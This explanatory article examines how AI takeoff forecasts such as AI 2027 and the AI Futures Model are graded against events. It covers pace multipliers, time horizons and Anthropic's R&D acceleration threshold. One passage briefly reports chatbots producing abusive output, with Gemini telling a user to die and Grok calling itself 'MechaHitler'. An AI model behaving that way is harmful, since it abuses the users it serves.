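In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model, which changed both the method and the starting milestone. The takeoff forecast counted from the superhuman coder, which had to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast as a company's human coders. The new model counts mainly from the automated coder, which only has to match the output of those human coders working without AI. On the same path of progress, the automated coder arrives first, so the lag from it to superintelligence is longer. Comparing lags from the two forecasts therefore requires checking which coder each lag starts from.

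The team also dropped the 30-fold requirements from its definition of the superhuman AI researcher and added a milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The new model simulates the research itself instead of using human-only years. In the simulation, AI first takes over the coding, then improves at research taste until it no longer needs human researchers. The speed of progress depends on labor, research taste and the computing power available for experiments, which now grows over time. Some simulated takeoffs last only months, while others stall until more chips arrive.

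Much of the difference from the 2025 forecast comes from how long each doubling of the multiplier takes compared with the one before. In the old forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long. In the new model, with Lifland's median inputs and improvement in research taste alone, each takes about 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling took two months, for example, ten doublings would take about six and a half months at the old ratio and more than four years at the new one. Growth in computing power makes the actual difference smaller, and Lifland's inputs still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

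The joint model also links earlier arrival of a superhuman coder with faster takeoff. The doublings shortened at least as steeply as in the 2025 forecast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where the coder arrived in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure this link was right, because a coder that arrived later would have more chips.

In an August 2026 version, AI Futures Project added the training run, so a software discovery has to go through training before it improves the AI. This is close to Ord's concern about generation time. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

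The takeoff forecast had assumed its starting date, but the new model has to calculate one. At first it did so from time horizons, which are measured and published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the new model had 33 parameters, and one of them, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

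The August version added two other ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the calculation, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. He also assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so its rise from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. All three methods gave similar dates. The team found this somewhat encouraging, though AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

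The uplift method depends on a starting value that nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. If Kokotajlo's other inputs stay the same, the method predicts an automated coder in 33 months with an uplift of 1.2, and in 13 months with an uplift of 4.

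## Grading a dated scenario as its dates pass

A dated scenario gives readers another way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. As its dates pass, they can compare the story with events, work out how fast the world is moving relative to it, and shift the remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026, using the events that *AI 2027* had placed in 2025. They found AI moving at about 65% of the story's speed.

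### From a missed date to a speed

Their measure is the pace multiplier, which is how fast reality has moved relative to a dated scenario. At 1, events are keeping up with the story. At 2 they are moving twice as fast, and at 0.5 half as fast. For an event that has already happened,

pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed / time the event took.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It stood at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later, but OpenAI was there only in October, after six months. Two divided by six gives a multiplier of about 0.33. (This is a hand calculation from the dates, not one of the published scores.)

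Many predictions give a level to be reached by a date instead of a waiting time. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was 72% when the team wrote, and they predicted it would reach 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, which gives a rough multiplier of 0.19. This calculation assumes that every percentage point is equally hard to gain, which is doubtful near the top of a test.

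| Metric | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | Two different curves | Growth close to one of them | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | Behind |
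| Speedup of AI software research | Growth during 2025 | Late-2025 level about equal to the level first assumed for early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Continued growth, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two multipliers because the team had shared a faulty graph. Their April 2025 forecasting model produced many possible paths, some of which reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. The real horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from that group. But the curve on the graph rose faster than the model's own paths, and the real horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that curve's pace. A strict grader would use the graph, since most readers saw that prediction.

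To get an overall figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the metrics into categories and averaged the categories. Different ways of averaging gave results between 58% and 66%. For the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. AI Futures Project explained in a footnote that they preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The team thought its main uncertainty was how capable an AI would be with a given amount of computing power, and wanted to give more weight to measures of capability.

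A scenario's overall score can depend on whether the grader averages over predictions or over categories. Suppose the seven computing predictions each score 1, and the other eight, spread over four more categories, each score 0.5. The average of the 15 predictions is 0.73, but the average of the five category scores is 0.6.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of the story's prose was on pace. In the story's mid-2025, for instance, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI released an agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to find users. The story was clearly wrong about OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which it put at three to nine months. The real gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months.

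Other passages were hard to score. The scenario predicted no more incidents as extreme as the one in which Google's Gemini told a user to die, unless users provoked them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly unprompted and partly at users' urging, and Lifland and Kokotajlo left open whether this counted as such an incident. They also acknowledged that their description of how companies write rules for an AI's behavior and train it to follow them was already true when they published it. A loosely worded prediction is easier to meet than a numerical one, so "most qualitative predictions are on pace" is weaker evidence than the 65%.

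### Stretching the rest of the story

Once there is a multiplier, moving the remaining dates takes one line:

new date = April 2025 + (printed date − April 2025) / pace multiplier.

*AI 2027* has takeoff last from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those intervals lengthen to about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65), so takeoff would run from December 2027 to July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same range in rounder terms, late 2027 to mid-2029.

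They then corrected the estimate because they expected growth in training compute and in companies' research staff to slow down. They adjusted the AI Futures Model until it reproduced the stretched dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Dividing every date by the same number delays the start of takeoff by 11 months and lengthens takeoff from 12 months to more than 18. The grading supports the delay much better than the lengthening. All the graded predictions concern 2025, when people still did nearly all AI research, so they are evidence about when takeoff starts. Its length depends on how much AIs speed up research once they can do most of it, and benchmark scores from 2025 provide little evidence about that. Accepting the 65% but keeping the story's 12-month takeoff would put the end of takeoff in December 2028, seven months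 earlier than the formula does.

### The gradings of 2026

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything the story had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and put progress about a month behind. Four months of the story had taken about five, which is 0.8 times the story's pace. At that rate, events the story dates to January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

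In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that preliminary new data pointed to a pace of about 75%. Both this figure and the earlier 65% are averages since April 2025, so the rise implies a larger increase in the recent pace. At 65%, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the story. At 75%, the 15 months to July 2026 covered 11.3. The first half of 2026 therefore covered about 5.4 months of the story in six, a pace of about 90%.

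By August the estimate was between 70% and 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and how they were averaged. AI Futures Project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo treated this as additional evidence and moved his forecast one month earlier because of it.

The August grading also covered the story's first chapters set in 2026. The team called the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", "very on-point" and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", "more of a miss". In the latter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. The team thought they would have heard if anything like that had happened. The same chapter was closer on a smaller detail, putting the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, when the team estimated the real gap at about seven.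 The story also gives OpenBrain security good enough to stop criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The team did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, since neither was yet secure against AI agents.

Several of the scenario's figures are for the end of 2026, including an annualized revenue of $55 billion for the leading company. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September, when the scenario's figure was $38 billion. Actual revenue therefore took at most 17 months to grow as much as it does in 20 months of the scenario, a multiplier of at least 1.2.

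The time horizon prediction looks much worse. A central path from the original model has AIs completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Todd reported that the real 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April, and thought 6 hours by the end of the year looked on track. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, but at 50% reliability, an easier standard. The prediction will almost certainly fail, although the same metric was on pace a year earlier. A 20-fold shortfall in hours may still mean a lag of only months, because the predicted curve keeps getting steeper and may go through four or five doublings in that time.

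It is also unclear which number to grade. When the team drew an equally fast path with its newer model, the horizon at the end of 2026 was about a year instead of three weeks. A commenter on the February grading asked which of the two was the prediction.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's time-horizon metric is misleading. Naam compared the time horizons in *AI 2027* with figures OpenAI and Google have released on how well AI does their internal work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Benchmark tasks need answers that a computer can check, and real research is messier. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks can do a researcher's job. The comparison is a less fair test of the scenario's speed, because the scenario's team was forecasting METR's measure,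 not the companies' internal ones.

For the speedup of AI research, the latest comparison puts reality ahead. From METR's estimate of how much AI is accelerating work at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They placed that five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If November 2026 corresponds to the story's April 2027, then 24 months of story have taken 19, for a multiplier of about 1.26. (The story's own figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 isn't comparable, because it refers to software research alone and the 1.7 to AI progress as a whole.)

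In February this was one of the scenario's worst categories. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that the speedup was only 17% of what the team had predicted, by the team's own scoring. The swing from 0.17 to 1.26 in nine months probably reflects both a real acceleration and poor measurement. The February score relied on surveys and a trial of coding tools, and the November score on an assessment of a single company. The November figure also covers only one metric, so it can't replace the 70% to 90% average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the new evidence pointed to earlier dates but worried that some people were overreacting, because with exponential growth a small change in acceleration can move a date a long way.

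### How much to trust the number

Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and had an interest in a good result. But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it, so that others could check. They also chose 65% as their headline figure when they could have chosen 75% or 84%. Outsiders can redo the averaging, but they depend on the team for estimates that nobody else has made.

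The research speedup is the main one of these. The team wrote *AI 2027* before METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools. The team then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, which put its estimate for late 2025 roughly where it had originally thought the year began. Progress over the year was therefore almost zero when measured from the original starting point, even though there had been plenty from the revised one. One of the authors replied to a reader that this "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly. The low score fairly describes where reality stood, but it is misleading as a measure of the rate of progress, and only a rate can sensibly be used to stretch later dates.

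The choice of metrics matters as much. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected metrics not directly related to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction. In August the largest error was in public salience, a survey measure of how prominent AI is in people's minds, which had shown no progress. The team wondered whether it had picked a bad survey. But public attention does not make AI improve faster, so this metric arguably should not be included in an average used to move dates.

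For the August grading, the team also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions. These included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified and several predictions that had been mostly on pace, so the net effect is hard to guess. The February and August figures therefore come from different lists of predictions, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in early 2026.

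The range of 58% to 66% shows only how the result varies with the method of averaging, so it is not a margin of error. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 15 predictions are far from independent. For instance, more investment raises a company's valuation and also pays for chips, which make larger training runs possible. The February grading also covered only nine months. AI Futures Project expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

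The authors had expected a multiplier below 1, since the story moved faster than their median forecasts. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of early 2028 was about 34 months after publication, which implies a pace of 0.68, almost exactly the pace measured in the February grading. Lifland's median of 2030 implies a pace of roughly 0.37. On this evidence, the story was too fast, Kokotajlo's forecast was about right, and Lifland's was too slow.

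An independent tracker, run from Hamburg, gives each of 53 predictions a status instead of averaging them. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its maintainer adds up the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the emerging and untestable predictions makes it 27 of 31, or 87%. The maintainer noticed that most predictions about capabilities were late while those about security and government were often early, a difference that is lost in a single multiplier. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 acquires such skills in the story. The tracker is not a fully separate check, because its maintainer uses AI Futures Project's gradings as a reference point.

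A score also means little without knowing how other forecasters did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose respondents made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and the AI companies' combined revenue was about twice their forecast. Todd compared forecasts over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one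 in September 2026, and if so, the median was nearly three decades too late. *AI 2027* was accurate by comparison, since its story ran 10% to 30% too fast, and Todd counted it among the best forecasts.

### Late or wrong

Stretching the dates helps only if events are heading in the direction the scenario predicted. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". A scorecard written two years later covered eight of its predictions. Three were on track, including a huge rise in investment, two were open, two were too early to grade and one was wrong. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

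No pace multiplier can make that prediction correct, because the gap was supposed to widen. One reader called it a miss but not a clear one, since the downloadable models still trail. The scorecard's author had specified that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict, and stating such a condition in advance makes it harder to change the standard later.

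Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) described the years up to 2026 one at a time and has a mixed record on timing. It had AI matching human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in 2022. It also gave AI-written propaganda a large role, but an *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that such propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* the more speculative of the two scenarios. The 2021 scenario mostly extended ordinary progress, whereas *AI 2027* does so for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion, and its good marks so far are for the period before the explosion.

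Other forecasters give no credit for predictions that come true late. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and a year later its writers mark each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This method is stricter than a pace multiplier, but it loses information, because a prediction that comes true a month late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

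People who study forecasting tend to distrust allowances for lateness. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from political experts and, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), described how they defended the ones that failed. Some said they had only been "off on timing": a country they had expected to break up had not done so yet, but it would. Experts who had been wrong found such defenses more persuasive than did experts who had been right. The timing defense is sometimes true, since a forecaster can understand a process well and misjudge its speed, but it can't be shown to be false unless the forecaster gives a new date.

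A published multiplier supplies new dates, whereas an expert who is off on timing just says "not yet". Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65%, for example, puts the start of takeoff in December 2027. The multiplier also applies to every event in the scenario, so it can show that a prediction was wrong rather than late. At 75%, events the scenario places in mid-2026 should happen by about the end of that year. If China has not merged its AI projects by then, slow progress no longer explains why. A multiplier can also rise above 1 when events come sooner than predicted, as it did for research speedup in the November comparison, whereas people use timing as an excuse only when events are late.

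The multiplier can still become an excuse if the authors recalculate it often enough. Suppose progress stops at the point that *AI 2027* reaches in December 2026, 20 months into the story. A grading 40 months after publication would give a multiplier of 0.5 and put the next month's events at month 42. A grading after 60 months would give 0.33 and put them at month 63. Each time, the next step would be only two or three months away. Only the fall in the multiplier from one grading to the next would show that the scenario had failed, and the multipliers are comparable only if each grading uses the same predictions and starting values.

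## Testing a scenario that counts from an event

A grader can start checking a calendar-dated scenario as soon as its first date passes. Nobody can measure the lags in a milestone-indexed scenario until its starting milestone arrives. But most authors also have a view of how the world reaches that milestone, and readers can check that view much earlier.

### Before the start

Readers can check whether the earlier steps happen in the scenario's order. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Coding is also automated first in the AI Futures Model. If AIs became better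 than people at choosing experiments but still needed people to write the code, lags based on the usual order would need to be recalculated, whatever the year.

Readers can also watch leading indicators, which are measurements that should move before the milestone arrives. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that it probably was. The model had failed a test before any of its milestones arrived, though the team was not confident which part was wrong. The new evidence also did not settle when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, as the team's different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

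Some of the causes of a short lag can also be observed early. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, which people tend to conflate. Better AI supplies more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. Each link in this loop already operates weakly, so its strength can be estimated.

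Davidson thought the first link had turned out much stronger than expected. On the second link, AI labor had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running out of computing power for experiments. That ruled out the strongest claims about such a shortage, but not a later shortage, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. So the 2026 evidence moved Davidson strongly toward an earlier arrival date but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. This distinction is sensible because the loop still included people in late 2026, and the lags depend on how it runs without them.

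### After the start, or never

Once the starting milestone has happened, the lags become ordinary dated forecasts. They are still hard to grade, because there will be only one takeoff. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder within 13 months, and another gives 5%. If it does, the evidence favors the first forecaster by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the second by only 1.9 to 1 (95% against 50%). A fast takeoff would quickly provide strong evidence for a forecaster who expected one, but strong evidence against that forecaster would take much longer to accumulate.

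Wide ranges make this worse. Almost any outcome would fall inside Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the same lag, so only their median of 13 months is worth testing.

If the starting milestone never happens, nobody can test the lags. A government might ban the research, or the methods might stop improving just short of a superhuman coder. The claim "superintelligence follows within a year of the superhuman coder" would then be neither right nor wrong, and any bet on it would be called off.

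If a scenario counts from a milestone, its author can answer any critic with "not yet" until the milestone arrives, and can then deny that it has arrived. Suppose a company announces a superhuman coder, and two years later the superintelligence that the scenario predicted by then still doesn't exist. The author can point to some task on which the AI needed help and say that it was never really a superhuman coder. The forecast can't fail if the author uses the predicted lag to decide whether the milestone was reached.

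To prevent this, an author can fix the definition in advance and name someone else to decide when an AI has met it. The author can also set a date for conceding, such as "if there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2035, I will withdraw this scenario". This ties the scenario to the calendar, but much more loosely than dating its events would. If the author has to concede, the lags remain untested, and the author gives up only the claim that the scenario is a useful guide to the world we live in.

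Suppose a forecasting site asks, "How many months will pass between the first superhuman coder and the first superintelligence?" Before anyone can answer, the site has to define both terms and name the source it will use to decide when each has arrived. It also has to set a closing date, cancel the question if there is no superhuman coder by then, and decide how to score the answers if there is a coder but no superintelligence. Finally, it has to choose whether to count from the date a company builds an AI or the date the public learns of it. If a company built its coder in January and revealed it in June, that choice would move the start of the count by five months.

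### Has it already started?

In 2026 Anthropic came close to a milestone that it had defined in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the policy's July version as setting two conditions for this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect AI to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

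People who had studied the matter still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic published a risk report that described the speedup from AI as significant but still short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speedup above 2 plausible overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, judged that it already had.

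Cotra was relying on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks inside the company and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

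The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. From October 2025, the score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

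Faster progress alone does not show that AI is causing the speedup. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented this technique without help from AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

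Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimates to get the 1.7 that they compared with *AI 2027*. A hand calculation gives about the same answer. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate of 1, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7. The same calculation turns METR's 1.3 and 3 into 1.24 and 2.6.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not help other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which someone forecasting a lag would want to see. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

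METR took no payment for the work and is about as close to a named judge as the field has. But it depended on Anthropic's permission for access, and Bot Mutiny reported that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A judge whom an author names in advance therefore needs the right to see the evidence, and preferably to publish it.

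### Months of doubt about a lag of months

AI research becomes automated gradually rather than on a particular day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

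When takeoff starts on such a curve depends on which event marks it. In a post quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Starting the clock when AI leads the research, rather than when it does nearly all of it, would therefore move the start of takeoff about six months earlier, even with identical data. AI's share of the work may also be a poor measure of that work's value. In October METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

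Doubt about a measurement turns into doubt about a date by a simple rule:

uncertainty in the date = uncertainty in the measurement / speed at which the measurement is rising.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the starting milestone is the point at which AI alone has doubled the pace of progress. In one version of their calculation, Lifland and colleagues tried a figure of 1.2 for May 2026, alongside the 1.7 for November. The part above 1 then grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. If the true November figure is 2.6, AI passed the milestone about two months earlier, in September 2026. If it is 1.24, the milestone is about seven months away, in June 2027. Both figures are within the range that would not have surprised METR, so the starting date is uncertain by nine months.

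In the 2025 takeoff forecast, the median lag from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher was about four months. If two readings of the coder milestone gave dates nine months apart, as in the illustration, nobody could say whether that forecast had been right. A longer lag reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If superintelligence arrived in December 2027, the lag from the milestone in the illustration would be 15 months on one reading and 6 on the other, and anyone who had predicted a lag between those could claim success.

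The choice of what to measure adds further doubt. The clock could start from how much faster employees work, which a company can learn by asking them, or from how much faster the company makes progress overall. Overall progress speeds up less, because employees still have to wait for experiments and part of the progress comes from bigger training runs. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would require a staff speedup of roughly 4 to 9 times at first, and perhaps 10 times after some months, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

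Others convert speedups to progress differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a speedup of about 5 times would double progress, and gives about 8 times as the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speedup it was then observing, or about 40 times. Under Kokotajlo's assumption that the part of the speedup above 1 doubles every five months, going from 5 to 8 takes four months and going from 5 to 40 takes sixteen. So the same survey answer could mean that AI has just doubled progress or that the doubling is more than a year away.

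Better surveys would help with some of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, recommended surveying more employees, changing how the questions were framed and offering more finely graded answers. It also recommended that Anthropic report more of the kind of evidence that changes early.

An author can avoid part of the problem by defining both ends of a lag on the same scale. If the second milestone in the illustration is the point at which AI alone makes progress 5 times as fast, it comes 6.6 months after the doubling at the same rate of growth. If the measurement always shows only half of AI's true contribution, both milestones will seem to come 3.3 months late, but the lag between them will still be 6.6 months. This works only while the error stays the same size, which is doubtful because, as METR noted, Anthropic's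 models are getting close to the top scores on many of its benchmarks. It also doesn't help with a lag that ends in superintelligence, because nobody knows how to place superintelligence on the scale.

Outsiders face a further delay, because companies use their best models before they release them. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration became hard to deny only when the chart included Anthropic's unreleased models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth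 expected public release. If the first group is right, the public may not learn that the starting event has happened until several of the predicted events have happened too.

### A date needs a definition too

Even when a forecast gives a year for a milestone, people still need a way to tell whether the milestone has been reached. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set out to test this prediction in late 2025 in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and he first had to work out what the prediction meant.

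Anthropic had described powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Greenblatt listed three things such an AI should be able to do with little or no human help: run AI research at least about as fast as people would, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a given company in most fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027.

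That wording favors Anthropic, because the prediction would not count as a miss if an AI could do even one of the three things, or might be able to. Anthropic's phrasing ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt had to guess how confident the company was. He settled on about 50%, while his own estimate was about 6%. If Anthropic was 50% confident, a miss would prove little by itself, because half of all such predictions should fail.

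Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027 to find out who was right, because if Anthropic was, people would need to change their plans well before then. Amodei had made one earlier prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thought this was a poor test, because the share of code AI writes is a weak measure of how much useful work gets done. Events have since supported his view. By August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, but the company still did not believe that its research was going twice as fast.

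Anthropic had supplied no other steps, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, shortened it to 60% of its length, and worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027.

| Date | What should have happened if powerful AI is to arrive in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
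| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research |

To check the task lengths, Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizons, guessing that real work inside a company is harder for AI than METR's tasks are. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, or about 13 after halving. Even if "many months" means only three, or about 500 working hours, the September step is more than five doublings away, which would take about a year and a half at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but probably not by a year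 and a half.

The speed of engineers suggests the opposite. If the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally reported is anywhere near right, they had passed the September figure of 5 by early November. Greenblatt had tied the two measures together, but they have diverged. Self-reports are the weaker evidence, so events are probably behind the timeline, and METR's October finding suggests that the December step will be late too. But Greenblatt's own expectations were also too low. He had thought AI wouldn't usually complete an engineer's full day of work until early 2027, a level that the halved horizon had already passed. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

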